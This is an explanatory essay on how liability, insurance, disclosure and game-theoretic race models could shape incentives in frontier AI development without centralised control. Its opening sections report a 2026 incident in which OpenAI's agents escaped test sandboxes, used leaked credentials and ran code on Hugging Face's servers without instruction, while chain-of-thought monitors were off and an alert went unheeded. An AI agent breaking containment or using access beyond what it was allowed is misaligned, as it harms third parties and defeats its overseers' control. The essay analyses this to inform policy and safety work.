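# Using political institutions to shape incentives in AI development without centralised control

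## Why AI developers and states take risks that others bear

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest level of capability. Their decisions about speed and caution affect many people who have no part in making them. Governments make comparable decisions when they choose how far to hurry or restrain the developers on their territory. Both developers and governments can gain by moving fast while other people bear much of the risk.

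Political institutions can alter that calculation. An institution is a lasting set of rules, with someone to apply them, that changes what people and organisations gain or lose by their choices. Examples include the law of damages, which judges apply, and a treaty with an inspectorate. A company's promise to behave well does not qualify, because the company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Institutions can let many separate developers decide what to build, whereas under centralised control one body decides who may develop advanced AI and how, or develops it itself.

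### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where programmers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into its servers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. (An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that works through a task in many steps and can run code or use other tools.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The test is so hard that OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks.

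The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. They found flaws in a server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, turned it into a message board, and used it to reach the internet. On July 10 one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and collected more credentials there. Most of them already had the answer, but they reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

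OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. A team inside the company saw an agent using the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27 a security tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the message board, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the package server failed under the agents' activity, and OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests. The company also had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

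Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, neither it nor OpenAI knew that an OpenAI model was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

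### Who paid

Axios reported that the agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its engineers could not always tell genuine attack code from test fragments the agents had scattered. The company also replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists, went to the police and advised its users to change their access tokens. OpenAI also found that its agents had breached four other services.

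Economists call a cost like this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the monitors off.

Externalities lead to too little care when developers weigh the cost of a precaution against only their own share of the harm it prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a break-in by ten percentage points, and that a break-in does $50 million of damage in total. The precaution prevents $5 million of damage on average, so it is worth buying. But a developer that bears only a fifth of the damage saves just $1 million on average, so it does better not to buy it. Its share would have to exceed 40 per cent before the precaution paid for itself. More generally, let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *d* the amount by which it lowers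 the probability of harm, *H* the harm, and *s* the share of the harm that the developer bears. A developer that considers only its own finances buys the precaution when *c* < *s* × *d* × *H*, but society as a whole gains whenever *c* < *d* × *H*. The developer therefore skips precautions that cost more than its own expected saving, even when they cost less than society's.

OpenAI bore some of the harm in the real case. Its agents also broke into its own systems and read 956 stored secrets. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent 3 million hours of processor time on the investigation. Experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have drawn it from its existing research budget. Even the upper figure is less than 0.002 per cent of investors' $852 billion valuation of the company in March. A larger threat to OpenAI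 was that the affair might lower the price of its shares in a planned stock-market listing. That threat is a real incentive to prevent harm, but only harm that becomes public and that somebody traces to its source.

It is much less clear that OpenAI will bear the victim's losses. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, chose not to sue. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for work on cyber-defence and the full record of the agents' actions, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). Delangue told CNN that a firm of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the biggest developers, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). The law was also unsettled on whether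 an agent counts as an extension of the company that runs it. In late September, however, a public interest law group sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants an order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

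### What competition adds

Because of externalities, even a developer with no competitors would skimp on precautions whose benefits go to others. Competition adds a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The most important form of this problem in AI is a race, in which each side takes less care because the other may otherwise win.

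OpenAI's response to the break-in illustrates how precautions can slow a developer down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and held back its largest planned training run of that kind. If every developer took such precautions, their order in the race would hardly change, and each would be safer from the others' agents as well as its own. But a developer that takes them alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Researchers use formal models of races to work out when this disadvantage is enough to make every developer careless.

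OpenAI was under commercial pressure. ThePrint reported that its rival Anthropic had overtaken it in annualised revenue and in AI coding tools, and that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a US listing in June after raising $122 billion in March. Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* argues that OpenAI's recklessness came after it fell behind Anthropic, and that this was probably not a coincidence.

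The timing is only weak evidence that competition contributed. OpenAI's own account lists more ordinary causes: training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, monitors did not cover the tests, and the managers who handled the July outage never learned the significance of observations made in May. An organisation with no rivals could make the same mistakes. Delangue also described a basic lapse, telling Forlini that constant checking of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring", and some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. Haste may have made such lapses more likely, but nobody has shown that it did.

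There is better evidence that competition makes it hard for a company to sustain restraint. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found no assurance that either company would give itself enough time, and listed market pressure among the factors that would decide how long the caution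 lasted. Outside researchers cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* doubted that one developer's slowdown would change much by itself.

### Who gains from speed

Several groups with a stake in an AI developer have their own reasons to want it to move quickly. Investors profit if the company grows quickly and lists its shares at a high price. They can lose only the money they put in, however much damage the company does to others, so a gamble with a large upside looks better to them than to a bystander.

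Staff who own shares in an AI company stand to make millions, and in some cases billions, if it goes public. They are also the first to see the risks, and some resign over them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, left and called its safety culture broken. Such departures inform the public, but they also remove cautious people from decision-making.

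Suppliers earn more when developers train more. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed calls to slow down after the incident. He said that if experiments had become unsafe "we have to shut the labs down", and he pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents. A chip supplier can consistently favour liability and oppose a slowdown, because liability falls on its customers. Companies that rent out computing power also profit from speed, but they are more exposed to attacks by rogue agents. The agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, on their way to Hugging Face.

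Governments hope for economic growth, tax revenue and military advantage, and they worry that a rival state will get these first. A state that restrains its developers bears the burden at home, while part of the benefit goes to foreigners whose servers stay intact, so states face an externality and a race of their own. Different parts of a government also act separately. The White House got six large technology companies to promise to "self-police" AI development, while the attorney general of Alabama, whose office answers to different voters, sent OpenAI a subpoena over the break-in.

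### Three things that a state can centralise

People who object to centralised control of AI may be objecting to centralised rule-making, centralised enforcement or centralised AI development. A state can centralise one of these without centralising the others.

Rule-making is centralised when one legislature writes a rule for everybody, as the US Congress did in 1986 with a federal statute against computer hacking. The statute binds every software firm in the country but leaves each to decide what software to write.

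Enforcement can be centralised even when rule-making is not. Two companies that sign a contract write their own terms, and state courts can enforce them. If OpenAI had signed a contract to supply Hugging Face with $100 million worth of computing power, a judge could have enforced it without helping to draft it or telling OpenAI which models to train.

A state can have strong power over development without taking it over, as aviation shows. US regulators can ground an aircraft type that fails their safety standards, but Boeing and Airbus still choose their own designs and compete for the same customers. (Robinson wants AI developers to learn from aviation's safety experts.) By contrast, in the Manhattan Project the US government built the first atomic bombs and chose the designs, sites and staff itself.

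Under centralised control of AI, a single authority decides who builds what and how. The arguments for such an authority deserve separate consideration, but one can object to it without objecting to a strong state. The boundary between strong regulation and centralised control is a matter of degree, however. If any developer can obtain a licence by meeting published standards, the decision about who develops AI remains dispersed. But if an official can refuse the licence for any reason they think good, that official is in effect making the decision.

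### Four ways to change a choice

An institution can change a decision by changing what the decision-maker stands to lose or gain, what information the people concerned have, or what the decision-maker expects others to do. For example, on June 27 OpenAI's on-call staff had to choose whether to stop the test or let it run.

If OpenAI had been certain that it would have to pay for all the damage its agents did to others, letting the test run would have cost it more. A government contract open only to developers with a good record of stopping suspect tests would have rewarded it for stopping. With better information, the staff would have known what their colleagues had seen in May, or outsiders would have known that the agents were getting onto the internet. And if OpenAI could have counted on its rivals to halt their own tests after a similar alert, it would have fallen less far behind them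 by halting this one. The main instruments differ in which of these four methods they use.

| Instrument | What it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Cost | The developer pays for harm to outsiders |
| Insurance | Cost, information | The premium rises with the risk that the insurer finds |
| Disclosure, whistleblower protection, audit | Information | Outsiders and managers learn of dangers earlier |
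| Taxes and tradable permits | Cost | Risky activity carries a price before any harm occurs |
| Public money | Reward | Grants and purchases go to careful developers |
| Competition policy, control of chips and cloud computing | Reward, cost | The value of a lead changes, as does the price of the means to gain one |
| Agreements among developers | Expectations | Each can count on the others' restraint |
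| Bargains between states | Expectations, reward | States limit themselves together or share benefits with those that do |

Law-making by several governments does not add a fifth way. It spreads the power to use these four among several authorities.

The instruments also depend on one another, and most of them depend on information. Hugging Face could not have sought compensation from anyone on July 16, because it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI later asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters on July 19, outside that period, so an insurer or court judging that episode would have to rely on OpenAI's account.

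## How penalties and rewards change a race between developers

Formal models of races use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. These models can indicate how large a penalty or reward would have to be to make developers careful. They are far simpler than the AI industry, and a small worked example covers most of their important ideas.

### The two-developer example

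In this example with invented figures, two developers compete for a prize of 100, representing the profit from leading the market. Each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, they split the prize evenly. If only one is fast, it takes 80 and leaves its rival 20. Being careful costs a developer 10. Each fast developer causes accidents that cost it and its rival 15 each on average, and creates a 10 per cent chance of 600 in harm to outsiders.

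Two careful developers receive 50 each and spend 10 on care, so each ends with 40. Both developers lose 15 for each one that is fast. If only one is fast, it ends with 80 − 15 = 65, and its careful rival ends with 20 − 10 − 15 = −5. If both are fast, each ends with 50 − 30 = 20.

| A developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 40 | −5 |
| It is fast | 65 | 20 |

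A developer gains 25 by choosing speed over care, whether its rival is careful (65 instead of 40) or fast (20 instead of −5). It gets 30 more of the prize and saves 10 on care, but loses 15 to accidents. Both developers therefore choose speed and end with 20 each, although they would have had 40 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Outsiders lose 60 on average for each fast developer. Including those losses, the combined payoff to developers and outsiders is 80 when both developers are careful, 0 when one is fast, and -80 when both are fast.

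A penalty can switch the developers' choice from speed to care if the expected penalty, which is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is above 25. At 30, for instance, a developer with a careful rival gets 35 from speed and 40 from care. At 20, both developers stay fast and treat the penalty as a business expense. A fine of 100 therefore works only if the chance of paying it is more than one in four. If the chance is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 250.

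A reward for care has the same threshold. A government that paid 26 to every careful developer would get the same behaviour, but it would have to pay both developers, whereas a penalty that deters both is never collected. The reward or penalty must also apply to both developers. If only one faces the penalty, that developer becomes careful and its payoff drops to −5, while its rival gets 65.

### Racing to the Precipice

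*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which any number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, *μ*. It then picks any safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

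A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When *μ* is small, almost any team can overtake the others by dropping its precautions.

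Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

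*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

and teams choose full safety if this figure is 1 or more.

The formula shows why more teams can mean more danger. An extra team makes each competitor less likely to win without cutting corners, so each has less to lose by cutting them, while the gain from doing so stays the same.

More knowledge can also raise the danger. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

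| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team needs only enough speed to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. It sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, so it takes more risk when the race is closer. Teams with no information about capabilities can't tell how close the race is, so they choose a single intermediate level of safety. This is less dangerous on average than when capabilities are public.

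Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. When both *μ* and enmity are low, the race can be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

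Armstrong and colleagues do not include a penalty, but one is easy to add. Suppose the team that causes a disaster loses a further amount *F*. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, the same balancing of gain and cost leads them all to choose full safety once *F* reaches (*e* × *n*)/*μ* − 1. With the values in the table, the penalty must be one and a half times the value of success for five teams, and four times that value for ten. A penalty that is adequate for a few developers may therefore fail once others join.

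### Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

Other models use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating their best response. Researchers then work out which behaviour spreads. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to AI, using a baseline model from *To regulate or not* (2019).

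In a population of 100, players race in pairs for 100 rounds on average. A safe player pays a cost of 1 each round and advances one step. An unsafe player pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The two players share a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins 10,000. A player that wins by unsafe means loses everything with probability *p*.

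Because the final prize is so much larger than the other payoffs, the outcome depends almost entirely on *s* and *p*. A population of unsafe players earns more than a population of safe ones if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. But unsafe behaviour spreads whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe player always beats a safe one to the prize. If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the players as a group do better by taking the risk. Between 0.33 and 0.78 is a dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off safe but unsafe players take over. Above 0.78, safe development spreads without intervention.

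Han and colleagues then let safe players punish. A punisher slows an unsafe rival in the following round but also loses some speed itself. In practice, a punisher might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate. If punishment stops the rival completely, punishers have the advantage over unsafe players throughout the dilemma zone, even if punishing also stops their own progress. Weaker punishment helps in part of the zone.

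Below a risk of 0.33, however, strong punishment that places little burden on the punisher suppresses unsafe development that would have benefited the group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) explores a remedy in which players can promise each other to develop safely and are punished if they break the promise.

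Rewards work less directly than penalties. A rewarder gives up some of its own speed to make another safe player faster, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Safe players that accept help without giving any do better than rewarders, so rewarders stay rare, but they still help safe players displace unsafe ones. In the dilemma zone, rewards beat punishment only when the giver loses a lot of speed and the receiver gains even more, for example when the giver loses 1.5 steps a round and the receiver gains 3. But rewards don't discourage fast development where the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

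This advice needs a correction before governments apply it to AI. In the baseline model, only the unsafe player bears the risk, so "the group" means the developers. A gamble can be worthwhile for developers who may win the prize but bad for people who share only the harm. Counting outsiders' losses narrows the range of risks in which punishment slows useful innovation. The punishers are also rivals with their own reasons to slow a competitor, whereas a public authority would at least not be competing.

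### What helps rivals to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when companies can be careful on the understanding that others will be too. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They give five factors, and four of them correspond to entries in the payoff table above. Cooperation is more likely when

- both developers gain a lot if both are careful (40 each in the example);
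- a developer that is careful alone does not lose much (it falls to −5);
- a developer that takes advantage of a careful rival does not gain much (it gets 65);
- both suffer if both are careless (20 each);
- the developers trust each other.

Trust makes no difference in the two-developer example, because a developer gains 25 by being fast even when it is certain that its rival will be careful. Trust matters only when each developer prefers to be careful as long as the other is, and something other than trust may have to change the payoffs before that is true. Of the strategies that Askell and colleagues propose, stronger incentives to meet safety standards would change the payoffs most directly. They also suggest correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems and being more open to oversight.

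They assume that companies care only about profit, not because they believe it but to study something close to the worst case. They warn that treating companies this way can lead them to behave this way. They also accept that the first company to build a product may have no lasting advantage, since later ones can learn from its mistakes, and in that case speed is worth less.

### Uncertain payoffs and real players

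The threshold of 25 is exact because the payoffs are known. A real regulator would have to estimate what speed is worth to a developer and how dangerous it is. Developers will treat a penalty that is too low as a business expense, while one that is too high may stop development that was worth the risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) points out that data on the risks of a technology are scarcest early in its life, so simple sanctions or rewards cannot fully solve the problem.

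It is also uncertain whether people respond to expected losses as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and matched them in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which paid more and moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at a random moment, when the player in front won 100 units. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on their group. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds ran half that risk.

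According to game theory, players should begin by playing safe at 90 per cent but not at 60. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90 per cent, but they found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, also did not predict how safely they played.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

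These patterns are suggestive at best, because the researchers had not predicted them and the study's design cannot show whether they are causal or coincidental. The participants were also individuals playing a short game, not companies with boards and lawyers. If companies behave the same way, each careless move makes another more likely, so preventing the first may matter more than increasing the penalty.

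Language models would be cheaper test subjects, but they are not yet reliable. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. They found that a model could recite the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race, and that its choices could change when the same game was presented differently.

### Hidden carelessness

Carelessness can be penalised only if somebody notices it. If nobody had traced the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI, the company's expected penalty would have been zero, however large the official fine.

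A developer also needs to observe its rival to make its own restraint depend on the rival's. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Each can slow down, expecting the other to do the same. This cooperation is harder to sustain if a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

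Detection speed also matters in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which assumes that a firm that stops developing can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, the firms may never stop, and disaster is then certain. If it is shorter, both eventually stop, but each prefers that the other stop first. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is not the kind that would keep racing regardless. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, and speeding up detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

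Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals could raise the danger, which seems to conflict with these results, but the developers in their model can do less with that knowledge. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see what a rival does and respond. Rules that reveal a developer's conduct in time for others to respond should therefore help more than a public ranking of who is ahead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races between states and likewise finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk.

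### How much the prize matters

Armstrong's race has one winner. Askell and colleagues point out that real AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay in front, in which case a lead is valuable only while it lasts. In the two-developer example, if the only developer to choose speed received 60 instead of 80, its gain from speed would fall from 25 to 5, and an expected penalty of 6 would be enough to outweigh it.

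Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. He models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, three developers race through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period lengthens to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 per cent.

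Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of that gap. Removing it after developers have been made to bear the whole danger closes less, because the prize then tempts them less. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's illustrative scenario and fitted the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. His numbers illustrate how the two forces could combine and are not forecasts.

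The two-developer example is lopsided in the same way. If a fast developer had to compensate its rival for the rival's accidents, its gain from speed would fall from 25 to 10, and it would still choose speed. If the developers split the prize evenly whatever they did, a developer would lose 5 by choosing speed.

When more developers compete, each has a smaller chance of winning the prize unless it speeds up. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that share a fixed total of resources, with each firm dividing its share between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Developers in Gan's model also race harder as their number grows. What governments should do about the number of firms is a separate question for competition policy.

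The two models differ in emphasis on whether one developer can get its rivals to slow down by doing so first. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a convincing commitment by one firm should lead its rivals to slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. In Gan's calibration, rivals only partly match one developer's slowdown, which achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. He adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize is structured and may not be favourable.

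### When a disaster would hurt everyone

Accidents in the two-developer example are survivable, and each fast developer adds the same amount of danger. Suppose instead that the first developer to go fast might ruin the whole market, a risk that lowers each developer's average payoff by 45, and that a second fast developer lowers it by only 15 more. A developer now prefers care if its rival is careful (40 from care, 35 from speed) but prefers speed if its rival is fast (−35 from care, −10 from speed).

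Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Both developers can choose to be careful without any penalty, but only if each is confident enough that the other will be careful too. With these payoffs, a developer should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above five in six. An expected penalty of 10, which would achieve nothing in the original example, lowers that threshold to one in two.

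*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, argues that the real race has this structure. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, and *D* the harm from a disaster that strikes everyone. If neither side builds, both get nothing. If one side holds back, the other does better to hold back too when the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10 per cent. Some heads of AI companies have put the risk at that level or higher. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question about two states that could agree to a moratorium.

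Other research reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects the technology to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

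These authors disagree mainly about whether one developer's restraint makes a disaster less likely. If a fast rival creates all the danger alone, a developer that holds back gives up the prize without making anyone safer. The sacrifice may be worthwhile if it leads the rival to hold back too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms only race when the danger is low, may either race or slow down together when it is intermediate, and have no racing equilibrium when it is high. The firms in their model count only their own lost profits. Making firms bear some of society's losses as well would lead them to slow down over a wider range of dangers, which is a reason to use penalties even where developers already fear a disaster.

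A penalty imposed only after a disaster cannot deter a developer that expects the disaster to destroy the company or the courts. Armstrong's model sets everyone's payoff from a disaster at zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) observes that this implies the disaster hits all firms equally, and a firm with nothing left cannot pay a fine. For harms on that scale, the penalty has to apply to careless conduct before the disaster, such as running a dangerous test with the monitors off.

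## Liability for harm

Lawsuits are the most familiar way to make careless conduct costly. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless injury, lets victims demand money from whoever harmed them. Developers remain free to decide what to build, and nobody has to list the dangerous designs in advance, because courts consider each injury after it has happened and decide who pays for it.

### From injury to payment

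A victim has to win several arguments before receiving any money. Suppose Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. It would first have had to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to take care not to harm a company in Hugging Face's position. Few defendants dispute this duty when a careless act breaks somebody's leg. US courts are more reluctant to recognise a duty when the loss is purely financial, and a judge might treat the cost of rebuilding servers as purely financial.

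Hugging Face would then have had to prove breach, meaning that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would have. The monitors that OpenAI had not switched on and the alert of June 27 would have been useful evidence. Some victims can instead use product liability law, which requires them to prove a defect in the product, such as a dangerous design. It is uncertain whether that law covers AI agents. Anthropic told prospective investors that courts might treat agents' actions as products, services or something else (Wang and Godoy, *Anthropic affirme que les agents d'IA incontrôlés représentent un risque juridique incertain*, Reuters, in French).

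The third argument is about causation. Hugging Face would have had to show that it would have escaped the damage if OpenAI had been careful. It would have had help from OpenAI's own estimate that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Many victims will have less evidence, because most of it is in the developer's records, which they can demand only after starting a lawsuit.

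Next, the court puts a value on the damage. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. US courts can add punitive damages, usually when the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly. The victim then has to collect the money from the defendant's assets or insurer.

Each of these stages reduces the expected penalty. A claimant with an 84 per cent chance of success on each of duty, breach, causation and damages wins only about half the time. Most claims settle out of court, but the two sides bargain with those odds in mind.

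### Negligence and strict liability

US judges sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 definition of carelessness, under which a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. This is the condition *c* < *d* × *H* from the Hugging Face example. A developer that has to pay for all the harm that results from omitting such a precaution saves money on average by taking it.

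Under strict liability, a party must pay for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. In simple cases this leads to the same precautions as a negligence rule. The developer pays for every accident, so it takes any precaution that saves more than it costs.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they allow, a distinction Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, draws in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large test of AI agents is worth $3 million to its developer but does an average of $4 million of damage to outsiders, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a developer that takes those precautions pays nothing, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $4 million, so it cancels the test.

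In negligence cases, courts usually ask how carefully someone did something and seldom whether they did it too often, though a court could in principle find that running the test at all was negligent. In AI, the amount of activity includes how many agents a company runs and how soon it trains its next model. A negligence rule would therefore do little to slow a race between developers that each take the customary precautions.

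Strict liability also encourages developers to invent precautions, because a developer that pays for every accident gains by finding new ways to prevent them. Negligence rules do less to encourage this, since a court can hardly call a developer careless for not using a monitoring method that does not exist. Under strict liability, the court also does not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field where practice changes every few months.

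Victims can prevent accidents too. OpenAI's agents, for example, used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online. If victims could always recover their whole loss, they would have less reason to protect their credentials, so courts often reduce the damages awarded to careless victims.

### When the developer cannot pay

In the two-developer example, choosing speed gains a developer 25 but creates a 10 per cent chance of 600 in harm to outsiders. If a court holds the developer liable half the time, it expects to pay 10% × 50% × 600 = 30. That is more than 25, so both developers choose care. But if a developer has only 400 in assets, it expects to pay 10% × 50% × 400 = 20, and it still chooses speed. A developer with assets below 250 would choose speed even if its victims always won in court.

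Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes, so the law does not fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that under strict liability, such parties take too little care whenever their assets are smaller than the harm. Under negligence, they do so only when their assets fall below a lower threshold.

Taking due care removes all liability under negligence, so a developer may take a precaution that it would skip under strict liability. Suppose a developer with assets of 400 could do harm of 600, and a precaution costing 5 would cut the chance of this from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The precaution prevents 6 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, the developer skips it because it saves the developer only 1 per cent of 400, which is 4. Under negligence, the developer buys it because it expects to pay 3 per cent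 of 400, which is 12, without the precaution and nothing with it.

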